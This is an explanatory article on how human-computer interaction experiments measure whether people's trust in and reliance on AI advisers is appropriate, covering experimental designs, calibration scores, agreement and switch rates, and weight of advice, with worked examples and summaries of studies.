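# How experiments decide whether a person's trust in an AI system is appropriate, and why their measures disagree

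## Trust, reliance and how the experiments are run

Trust in an AI system is appropriate when it matches how well the system does the task at hand. The idea comes from earlier research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control, where people sometimes relied on machines that were failing and ignored machines that worked. Researchers in human-computer interaction now study the same problem, mostly by experiment, with AI systems that advise people on decisions. They largely agree on the aim but not on what to measure, so two researchers can score the same behaviour in opposite ways.

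### One trial

In an invented but typical trial, a participant reads a hotel review and decides whether it is genuine or fake. She answers "genuine". The screen then shows an AI system's verdict, "fake". She rereads the review and changes her final answer to "fake". The review was genuine. She judges a few dozen more reviews in the same way, then fills in a questionnaire, where she rates her trust in the system at 5 out of 7.

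Her rating of 5 out of 7 is evidence of her trust. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and later surveys have kept this definition. Her change to "fake" is reliance, an action visible in the log. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. If the AI labels 80 of every 100 such reviews correctly, that figure stays the same whatever she feels about the system or does with its advice.

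On this review, she gave up a right answer by relying on the system. But if she gets only 60 in 100 reviews right on her own and the system gets 80, following it is reasonable. Her change of mind was a mistake if we judge it by the result of this one trial, but not if we judge it by the policy behind it, and much of the disagreement over measures comes from which of these one judges.

Lee and See separated attitude from behaviour using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Lee and See knew that the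 most widely used definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. They objected that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour leads people to confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence.

People's beliefs about a system can also change without much change in their willingness to rely on it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped them calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

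### Why more trust is not the aim

A designer who believes in a product will want people to trust it more, but whether that helps them depends on the product. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways people can go wrong, and their terms are still used. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or biases their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation.

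Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who did not take into account how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in 10 of 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches all 10 but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The alarm will then produce about 100 false alarms and 10 real ones. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss every fault. Parasuraman and Riley also call it abuse when designers or managers automate a function without due regard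 for the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so the user is not always to blame for them.

Researchers settled on calibration as the remedy. As early as 1987, Muir presented a model of the dynamics of trust between humans and machines, intended to help calibrate users' trust in decision aids. Calibration now means the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities, a definition for which Lee and See cite Muir and Lee's earlier work with Moray. They add resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If calibration is the goal, an intervention that lowers trust in a poor system is as much of a success as one that raises trust in a good system.

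Many researchers still try to raise trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on calibration, few of them from healthcare. Many of the healthcare papers they found were left out because they aimed to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. They suspect this is because people in that domain tend to trust automated systems too little. They also excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation of the system's output. If an explanation raises trust from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, we can't tell whether that is an improvement without knowing how good the system is.

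### Three designs

The hotel-review trial has a two-stage design: the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. This is also called a judge-advisor system, with the human as the judge. Most recent studies use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used this design. Recording an answer both before and after the advice lets researchers see when people change their minds. They can then calculate the switch rate (how often a participant moves to the AI's answer) and every measure that depends on whether the participant was right to begin with, as well as simpler measures such as final accuracy. However, the design is somewhat artificial. People at work seldom write down an answer before they open the tool, and doing so may change how they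 treat the advice.

In a concurrent design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and answers once. Four of the 22 papers used this design, often within a series of experiments. The researcher can still measure how often the answers match the advice, how often people followed wrong advice or went against right advice, and how accurate they were, but can't measure switching, because there is no answer from before the advice. If a participant sees "fake" and answers "fake", the advice may have persuaded her or she might have answered "fake" anyway, and the log is identical in both cases. A comparison group that works without any AI helps a little, and about five of the papers made some comparison between advice and no advice. This gives the average effect of the advice on a group's accuracy, but not its effect on one person's answer to one case.

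In a delegation design, the participant chooses who does the task. Wischnewski and colleagues reason that delegating takes more trust than taking advice because the person depends more on the system. In their comparison, a person who gets advice can follow or reject each item, whereas a passenger in an autonomous car has to accept or reject the system as a whole. Some experimenters do let people delegate case by case. In a study by Jensen and colleagues, which the survey describes, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check an image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they got credit for both speed and accuracy. The experimenters could use the aid's reliability to define an ideal number of images to delegate, so that handing over 18 would count as over-trust and handing over only 10 as under-trust.

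*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) is a chapter about how operators choose between automation and a manual or less advanced means of control. Misuse here means using the automation too much, and disuse means using it too little. Possible causes include operators not realising they have both options, or misjudging how useful each one is.

In a delegation design, the researcher observes whether the participant hands a case over to the AI. A case that is handed over has no human answer to compare with the AI's, so agreement and switch rates don't apply. To judge whether handing it over was right, the researcher needs a separate estimate of how the participant would have done on it, such as from a round of cases the participant did alone.

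Trust by definition involves risk, so participants' answers should have consequences for them, whatever the experiment's design. Mehrotra and colleagues found some element of risk in 78.3% of the user studies they reviewed, usually points to win or lose (45.7%) or a bonus for good performance (21.7%). The rest left participants to imagine the dangers of the real task, or did not discuss risk. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that people in such studies showed trust, because misplaced trust had no consequences for them.

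The participants are seldom professionals. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Seven of the papers used a simulated AI. Researchers who write the advice themselves can decide beforehand which of it will be wrong.

### Coding a trial

For each two-stage trial, the researcher records whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right, which requires knowing the truth about the case. Raees and Papangelis write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so the hotel review is recorded as 1, 0, 0. If the participant had kept the answer "genuine", it would have been 1, 0, 1. There are eight possible patterns, and the measures differ in which patterns they count and in the names given to them. A concurrent trial has no first answer, so each of its four possible patterns covers two of the eight.

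The scheme works best on a binary task, one with two possible answers. If the participant answers "genuine" and the AI answers "fake", exactly one of them is right. If both are right or both are wrong, they gave the same answer. The digits therefore contain everything the researcher needs. If *h* is the first human answer, *a* the advice and *f* the final answer, each coded 1 or 0, then the participant ends in agreement with the AI exactly when *f* = *a*, and she has switched to its answer exactly when *h* ≠ *a* and *f* = *a*.

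It also becomes easy to work out who tends to be right when the two disagree. Suppose the participant is still right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 reviews, only the AI will be right about 32 times (0.8 × 0.4), and only the participant about 12 times (0.6 × 0.2). The AI is therefore right in about 73% of their 44 disagreements. If she had no other information, her change to "fake" was reasonable, even though it turned out to be wrong. If the review contained evidence that should have shown her the AI was wrong, there is more reason to fault her for switching.

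The code can miss disagreements and switches when a task has more than two possible answers. Suppose she thinks a bird is a finch, the AI labels it a sparrow, and it is a warbler. They disagree and both are wrong, but the code begins 0, 0, just as it would if both had answered "finch". If she now changes her answer to "sparrow", the code is 0, 0, 0, which doesn't show that she switched. A researcher with a task like this has to store the answers themselves, not just whether each was correct, and decide how to treat disagreements in which neither side was right.

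### Asking and observing

None of the three digits measures trust. Perceived trust is what participants report, typically in a questionnaire and sometimes in an interview. Demonstrated trust is what researchers infer from behaviour, such as following advice or handing over a task. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40% measured perceived trust, about 26% used behaviour and about 20% used both; the remainder were theoretical. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, a few experimenters have also tried physiological signals such as brain activity or eye movements.

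What the literature calls demonstrated trust is, by Lee and See's definition, really reliance. The measure assumes that the more often people use a system, the more they trust it, which does not follow from that definition. In the image-checking task, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, a participant who hands over 18 images may think highly of the aid or may simply want less work. Questionnaires come closer to measuring the attitude itself, but a score of 5 out of 7 has no obvious equivalent in percentages of correct advice, so it is hard to say whether the score is too high.

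Out of these materials researchers have built five families of measure:

- what people say about their trust, set against how well the system performs;
- agreement and switch rates, which are counts of how often people end up with the AI's answer or change to it;
- responses to correct advice and to incorrect advice, counted separately;
- the choice of who does the task, set against who is better at it;
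- the gap between people's decisions and those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

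## Trust as a belief that should match performance

To find out whether a participant has judged an AI system correctly, a researcher has to know what the participant believes about it. Behaviour is a poor substitute because people follow advice for many reasons. Two participants in the hotel-review experiment might have identical logs, each accepting the AI's verdict on 40 of 50 reviews. The first thinks the system is right about 80% of the time, while the second thinks it is barely better than chance but wants to finish quickly. If the system really is right 80% of the time, only the first has judged it correctly. The second needs better information about the system, but a designer who had only the logs would conclude that she needs no help.

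Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, say that time pressure and social conformity can make people act as if they trust a system when they don't. They therefore distinguish four things: the system's actual trustworthiness, its perceived trustworthiness (the person's assessment of it), trust, and trusting behaviour. In their view, people can rely on a system sensibly only if their assessment is accurate.

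### What it takes for trust to fit

Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against the system's capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent what they call distrust. Their graph has no numbers, but suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 100, and a rating of 80 matches a system that is right 80% of the time. A rating of 95 for that system would then be overtrust, and a rating of 50 would be distrust.

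Suppose next that someone whose trust has poor resolution uses several systems whose accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%, but all her ratings fall between 70 and 80. Her average rating may match the systems' average accuracy. But she overrates the worst system by 20 points and underrates the best by 20, and her ratings give her little help in choosing between them.

Trust also has to attach to the right part of the system, which Lee and See call functional specificity. If the AI is right about 90% of English reviews and 60% of Spanish ones, and sees equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 75%. A user who rates it 75% accurate in both languages is right about its overall accuracy but underestimates it on English reviews and overestimates it on Spanish ones. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) builds this specificity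 into its definition by treating trust as calibrated for a given user, system and scenario. It considers trust in the system as a whole calibrated only if this holds for all users and all scenarios. An experiment with one task can test only a small part of that standard.

Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time. Suppose the writers of fake reviews change their style, and the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% for a week. A user with high temporal specificity lowers her trust that week and raises it again afterwards. A user whose trust stays at the long-run average of, say, 85% is too trusting by 25 percentage points that week. Lee and See also count changes of context as part of temporal specificity, so a user who knows about the new style might lower her trust before she sees an error.

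A questionnaire at the end of an experiment can't capture this movement. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most studies had measured trust only at that point. In its experiment, 75 people completed 40 two-stage trials, using an automated aid while trying to recognise images they had seen earlier. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016) had found the same asymmetry in *How users adjust trust in automation*. They also found that the adjustments depended on both the quality of the recommendations and people's own ability to do the task.

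An asymmetry of this kind can keep trust too low indefinitely. Suppose each correct recommendation moves a person's trust 5% of the way towards 100, and each wrong one moves it 10% of the way towards 0. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the expected rises and falls balance when

0.8 × 0.05 × (100 − *T*) = 0.2 × 0.10 × *T*

which gives a trust level *T* of about 67. She revises her trust after every trial, always in the right direction, and it still hovers about 13 points below the aid's reliability. The rule is invented, and real people may well learn differently, but it shows that responsiveness to evidence is no guarantee of the right level.

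### Scoring the match

The simplest score compares a rating with the system's known reliability. If *T* is the rating and *r* the reliability, both in per cent, then

gap in level = *T* − *r*

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is under-trust. Ignoring the signs is usually safer when averaging gaps over a group. If one participant rates a 70% accurate system at 90 and another rates it at 50, their average gap is zero, although each is wrong by 20 points.

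The researcher also has to decide whether to compare trust with the system's long-run reliability or with its reliability on the reviews the participant saw. A system that is right 80% of the time in the long run may well be right on only 14 of a participant's 20 reviews. If she then rates it at 70, her rating matches what she saw, but her score against the long-run figure is −10. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* treats each momentary judgement of trust as accurate or inaccurate, so a person's gap at trial 10 may also differ from her gap at trial 40.

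Another way is to change the reliability and see whether the rating follows:

sensitivity = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With more than two levels of reliability, the researcher can fit a line relating trust to reliability and use its slope. If both are measured as percentages, the ideal score is 1. A score of 0 means the person's trust did not change with reliability, and a negative score means it moved in the wrong direction. Sensitivity is close to what Lee and See call resolution. They cite several studies in which some people's trust changed a great deal with the automation's capability and others' changed relatively little. A group's average slope would hide these differences.

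High sensitivity and a small gap don't always go together. Suppose the system improves from 60% to 90% and a participant's rating rises from 30 to 45. Her sensitivity is 15/30, or 0.5. Her trust has moved in the right direction, but the gap has widened from −30 to −45. If her rating had risen to 60, her sensitivity would have been a perfect 1, but she would still have been 30 points too low. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluated sensitivity and calibration separately. Its participants estimated how reliable a decision aid was, and the study varied how much they had seen of the aid and how noticeable its errors were.

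In the remaining method, the participant sees many answers from the AI, one at a time, and estimates the probability that each is correct. The researcher then compares these estimates with which answers were correct. This comparison gives a gap in level like the one above, and also shows whether the participant can pick out the wrong answers.

### Why the system has to vary

A participant who rates her trust in every AI system at 80 out of 100, whatever it does, will appear perfectly calibrated if the experimenter happens to test her with a system that is right 80% of the time. The experimenter could discover that she was ignoring performance only by also testing her with a system that is more or less accurate.

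In *Are We Measuring Trust Correctly in Explainability, Interpretability, and Transparency Research?* (2022), Tim Miller made a related argument about research on AI explanations. Researchers commonly gave participants a trust scale after showing them an explanation, and treated higher scores as a success. Miller objected that they usually had no way of knowing whether people should trust the model, and that trust in a poor model ought to fall. To show that explanations calibrate trust, an experimenter therefore has to vary how trustworthy the model is.

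With a good model and a poor one, each shown with and without the explanation, the test becomes a difference between two differences:

effect on calibration = (change in trust in the good model) − (change in trust in the poor model)

If the explanation raises trust in both models by one point, the effect is zero, and the explanation has only made people more trusting. If it raises trust in the good model by half a point and lowers trust in the poor one by a full point, the effect is 1.5. The effect is also 1.5 if trust falls by half a point for the good model and by two points for the poor one. People then tell the models apart better, but they may now trust the good one too little.

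Wischnewski and colleagues used a softer form of this requirement in their survey of calibration studies. A study had to define the system's ability, and ideally manipulate it, and then match trust to that ability, for instance by assuming that people would find highly reliable systems more trustworthy than unreliable ones. A study that relies on this assumption tests only whether trust ratings put the systems in the right order. Studies of how trust develops over time have often fallen short of Miller's standard too. According to *Trust Calibration in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, most of them recorded how people responded to single successes and failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant. Such studies can show that errors reduce trust, but not whether people would notice if the system became less reliable.

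The size of the manipulation also matters. It is easy to tell a system that is always right from one that is right half the time. But over 50 trials, a system with 80% accuracy will be right about 40 times and one with 85% accuracy 42 or 43 times, and chance alone moves each count by about three either way. A participant who rates the two systems the same may not have missed anything. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* similarly reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or larger differences in reliability.

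### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

If a correct belief about an aid's reliability is useful, people who hold one should do better at the task. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested this with three indices of calibration in one experiment. Perceptual accuracy was how close a person's estimate of the aid's reliability came to its true reliability at a given time. Perceptual sensitivity was how much that estimate changed when the true reliability changed, and trust sensitivity was how much the person's trust rating changed in response to the same change.

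Merritt and colleagues had 155 students screen X-ray images with the help of an automated screener. Over successive blocks, the screener's reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some students and fell from 95% to 80% for others. The researchers then looked at how well the students did the task and how often they caught the screener's failures.

Only perceptual accuracy was significantly associated with either outcome. Students whose estimates were closer to the truth did somewhat better, but those whose estimates or trust tracked the changes more closely did not. Together, the three indices accounted for 9% of the variation in performance and 4% in catching failures. A researcher using only perceptual accuracy would therefore have reported that calibration helps, but would have found no such benefit using only trust sensitivity.

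This result counts against the view that calibration is the key to good performance, though the design may explain part of it. The screener was good in every block, and its reliability changed by only five points at a time. If following it was sensible at 80%, it was still sensible at 95%, so a student who noticed the improvement had little reason to act differently. Sensitivity should help more when a system goes from better than its user to worse. The positive finding also calls for caution, because attentive students may have been better at both estimating reliability and reading X-rays.

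### Judging answers one at a time

An estimate of a system's overall reliability is of limited use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Anna gives every answer a 70% chance of being right. Ben gives each right answer a 90% chance and each wrong answer a 60% chance. Anna's average matches the AI's accuracy, while Ben's average of 81% is 11 points too high.

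Researchers often score such estimates by expected calibration error. They group the answers by the estimate they received, find the absolute difference between the average estimate and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its size. Anna has one group, with an estimate of 70% and 70% correct, so her error is 0. Ben's error is 0.7 × |90 − 100| + 0.3 × |60 − 0| = 25 points, so he scores much worse than Anna on this measure.

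But Ben can tell the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, and Anna can't tell them apart at all. The usual score for discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Ben scores 1 and Anna scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Most people would rather have Ben check the AI's work, since he only needs to learn that his 60% means "wrong".

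Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both ideas to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The model's own confidence can be computed from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, if people had an AUC of 0.60 and the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.75 (invented figures), the discrimination gap would be 0.15.

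People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations so their wording reflected the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the size of the gaps may be different for current systems.

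The result is encouraging for belief measures because it identifies a cause that designers can address. People had been responding to the style of the explanations, and better wording gave them better information. But the benefit of closing the calibration gap depends on the model's own confidence being accurate. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, a user who matches its confidence will be overconfident too.

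### The problem of units

Everything so far has assumed that trust and performance share a scale. With percentages they do, but trust questionnaires usually produce something like 5 out of 7. Suppose the system is right 65% of the time on a task with two possible answers. Whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust depends on how the researcher converts it:

| Conversion of 5 out of 7 | Implied reliability | Verdict on a 65% system |
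|---|---|---|
| Divide 5 by 7 | 71% | 6 points too high |
| Count the distance from 1 to 7, so 4 steps of 6 | 67% | 2 points too high |
| Take the middle of the fifth of seven equal bands | 64% | 1 point too low |
| Let 1 mean pure guessing (50%) and 7 mean always right | 83% | 18 points too high |

Each of these is defensible, and the participant was not thinking of any of them when she ticked the box.

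People who rate their trust are rating more than accuracy, so a better conversion formula wouldn't solve the problem. Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust, which are how well the automation performs, whether its way of working suits the situation, and what its designers built it for. A participant may know that the AI is right 80% of the time and still give it 4 out of 7 because she has no idea how it reaches its verdicts, and it is hard to call that an error. The stakes also matter. Liebherr and colleagues call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements there. An accuracy of 95% may be plenty for hotel reviews but far too low for drug doses, so it could justify a high rating in one case and a low rating in the other.

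Sensitivity partly avoids the problem, because ratings that rise when the system improves have moved in the right direction whatever their units. But if ratings rise from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale while the system's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the change doesn't show whether trust is still far too low, which is often what a designer most wants to know.

Some researchers assess calibration without an independent measure of performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* accepts that a direct test needs such evidence, but its study had none, so participants judged for themselves whether their trust matched the system. Someone who badly overtrusts a system will normally think her trust is justified, so she will score well. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that assessing the balance between trust and capability gives more insight than measuring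 it objectively. Its example is a driver who gets ready to take over because she expects the car to ask her to, which might count as good calibration. This may be a useful way to study how drivers think, but it doesn't replace a measure of performance, because the driver's expectation can be wrong.

### Asking for percentages, and asking where they come from

A researcher can ask, "Of the next 100 reviews, how many will the AI label correctly?" instead of asking for a trust rating. An answer of 80 is in the same units as the system's accuracy, so the researcher can subtract one from the other. Merritt and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since the index that predicted performance was the one built on estimates of reliability at a given time.

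The drawback of asking people how often a system is right is that their answer measures a belief about the system, which for Lee and See is not yet the attitude of trust. Two people can agree that a system is right 80% of the time but differ in how comfortable they are depending on it. How well either the estimate or the attitude predicts behaviour is a separate empirical question. Still, if the aim is to find out whether people have judged the system correctly, it seems reasonable to score the estimate, since that is the part that can be correct or incorrect.

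Schlicker and colleagues reach a similar position from theory. Their trustworthiness assessment model describes how a person gets from a system's actual trustworthiness to the trustworthiness they perceive. The model borrows from psychological work on how we judge other people's personalities. We can't see that someone is extraverted, but we infer it from cues such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. A user likewise has to infer a system's trustworthiness from cues.

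The accuracy of her inference depends on four things. Suppose the hotel-review AI displays its past accuracy on similar reviews. This cue is relevant because it is related to how trustworthy the system is, whereas a polished screen design has little to do with that. The cue must also be available, and it won't be if the designer leaves it out. The user has to detect it, and she may miss it if it is in small print. She also has to use it properly. If she reads "80% accurate" and concludes that the AI is almost never wrong, her assessment is inaccurate even though the first three conditions were met.

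The model addresses a problem with measuring the gap in level, which is that people can estimate a system's accuracy correctly for the wrong reason. A participant who estimates 80% because the screen looks professional will score perfectly if the system is 80% accurate, but she will give the same estimate for a 60% accurate system with the same screen. An experimenter can detect this by changing the screen while holding accuracy constant, then changing the accuracy while keeping the screen the same. When an estimate is wrong, the experimenter can also use the model to look for the fault in what the system displays or in how the user interprets it.

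The model also covers what people learn from one another. A certifier assesses a system and issues a label, which serves as a cue for users who have never tried the system. Schlicker and colleagues point out that one person may rely on the label and another on her own experience, and end up with different views of the same system. A participant's error may therefore come from somebody else's assessment, and researchers can't detect this from a gap score computed only from her answers.

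The model is a conceptual proposal and does not provide units or a scale. Schlicker and colleagues treat trustworthiness as having several facets and include the person's own standards among the model's key concepts, so two users with different standards might both be right to assess one system differently. A researcher who wants a number still has to pick one facet, usually accuracy, and ask about that.

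## Agreement rates and switch rates

A participant's log shows how often she ended up with the AI's answer, whatever she believed about the AI. Suppose she judges 100 hotel reviews in a two-stage design. Her first answer matches the AI's on 56 reviews and differs on 44. Once she has seen the advice, she changes to the AI's answer on 22 of those 44 and keeps her own on the other 22. She never drops an answer that the AI shares. Her two rates are:

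agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all trials = 78 ÷ 100 = 78%

switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ trials with initial disagreement = 22 ÷ 44 = 50%

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) defined both rates this way in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) has the same two formulas.

### What the denominator does

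Only the agreement rate includes the trials on which the participant and the AI thought alike from the start. If *d* is the share of trials with initial disagreement and *s* is the switch rate, then

agreement rate = 1 − *d* × (1 − *s*)

as long as nobody drops an answer that the AI shares. A second participant who ignores the AI completely, but whose own first answers happen to match it on 78 reviews, also has an agreement rate of 78%. Her switch rate is 0.

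The difference is large in real data too. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people took advice from a panel of several AIs. On one task, when the panel was in consensus, the agreement rate averaged 94% and the switch rate 67%. In one condition with a divided panel, the agreement rate was 67% and the switch rate 21%. So "people relied on the AI 67% of the time" could describe either condition, depending on the denominator.

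A concurrent design has no first answers, so researchers have to estimate switching from a comparison group, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. Suppose 40% of people working without AI disagree with it about a certain review, but only 16% of those who see its advice do. The advice has apparently moved 24 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 60%. If everyone in the comparison group already agrees with the AI, the method sets the rate at zero. That seems too low, since nobody had anything to accept, and it means that reviews everyone finds easy pull the average down.

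The switch rate is also calculated from fewer trials than the agreement rate. If a participant judges 20 reviews and disagrees with the AI on four of them, one change of mind moves her switch rate by 25 percentage points. If she never disagrees, her switch rate is undefined.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use weight of advice:

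weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Suppose a participant guesses that a hotel room costs £100, the AI estimates £160, and she settles on £130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.5. She would have scored 0 by staying at £100 and 1 by moving to £160. A negative weight would mean she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 would mean she overshot it. On a task with two possible answers, she can only stay or switch, so each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, and the switch rate is the average of these weights.

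The details of scoring matter here as well. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), on advice from large language models, counts any positive weight as reliance, so a move from £100 to £101 would count the same as a move to £160. Averages can also mislead. Suppose that in one round the advice is £10 from a participant's first guess and she moves the whole £10, while in another it is £100 away and she moves £20. Her weights are 1 and 0.2, and their average is 0.6. But if the researcher fits a single weight to both rounds by least squares, the large gap dominates:

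(10 × 10 + 100 × 20) ÷ (10² + 100²) ≈ 0.21

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes this difference between the two methods. Its pooled weights were 0.65 for advice from a company's AI and 0.55 for advice from a personal AI, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

### The case for counting

An AI system affects a decision only if someone acts on its output, and agreement and switch rates measure this directly. Researchers can calculate both rates without knowing the correct answer, although *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists agreement and switching among the metrics that presume a known truth. A bank testing an AI that predicts whether borrowers will repay can calculate both rates the same afternoon, though it won't know for years who repaid. Researchers need the correct answer only to judge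 whether people were right to follow the advice.

The switch rate also has the advantage of excluding agreement that would have occurred anyway. But it depends on how people judge their own answer as well as how they regard the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in the first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting advice. Two groups could therefore have different switch rates because one is more confident in its own answers, even if both think equally well of the AI.

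### From reliance to calibration

To judge whether a switch rate of 50% is good or bad, we need to know how reliable the AI is. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke, who ran the 1994 experiment on expert systems, defined trust calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and the system's reliability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers usually test this by varying how trustworthy the AI is and measuring how much people rely on it.

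One version of the test asks whether reliance rises and falls with the AI's accuracy, or with its confidence in each answer. Suppose an experimenter shows confidence scores to half the participants. Those who see them switch in 80% of disagreements when the AI is confident and 40% when it is unsure. The others switch in 55% and 50%. The scores have widened the difference between the two kinds of case by

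(80 − 40) − (55 − 50) = 35 percentage points

This is the same calculation as in the earlier test of explanations on a good and a poor model, but with switching in place of trust ratings. The result is called an interaction, and a significant one counts as evidence that the scores helped people calibrate their trust. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

The other version compares how often people agree with the AI overall to how often the AI is right. By this standard, people rely on an 80% accurate system to the right degree if they agree with it about 80% of the time.

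### Stated and observed accuracy

In three experiments with crowd workers, Yin and colleagues tested whether people rely more on a model when it is more accurate. Participants read about someone who had been on a speed date, predicted whether that person wanted to see the date again, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. The data came from real speed dates, so the researchers knew the answers.

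In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues told 1,994 people that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, or told them nothing about its accuracy. Everyone then saw the same 40 dates with the same predictions. Over the first 20, people told 90% or 95% followed the model more than the rest. Stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in agreement rates and 6.1% of the variation in switch rates. Participants then saw their own score so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the last 20 dates, stated accuracy still had a significant effect but explained only 0.7% of the variation in agreement rates and 1.4% in switch rates. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference to either rate.

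The second experiment had 757 participants and a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%. The stated accuracy still affected how much people followed the model after they had seen it get everything right, but Yin and colleagues detected no effect after people had seen it get only 55% right. In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right, and then all saw the same predictions for the last 20. The model's record in the first half significantly affected agreement and switch rates in the second, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

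These results show that people's reliance responds to information about accuracy, but not that people relied on the model to the right degree. In the first experiment everyone received equally good advice, so people who were told the model was 95% accurate followed it more because of that figure, not because its advice was better. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model over the first 20 dates. Almost everyone else would have done better to adopt all its predictions than to keep their own, so a low stated accuracy discouraged people from using advice that would have helped them.

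The choice of rate also affected some of the findings. Yin and colleagues looked separately at participants who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy. Among the 71 who could earn the bonus and were told the model was 60% accurate, the switch rate rose significantly after the feedback, by 11 percentage points, but the agreement rate rose by only half a point. This can happen if people's initial answers disagree with the model more often after the feedback, which cancels out the extra switching. That is plausible here, because a group selected for good scores in the first half will tend to do a little worse in the second.

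Later work suggests that a clear accuracy figure may not be enough. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or team performance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adds that earlier experiments limited advice to fixed formats such as binary cues, whereas in open conversation an AI may reveal more about its competence or simply be more persuasive.

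### Confidence scores and explanations

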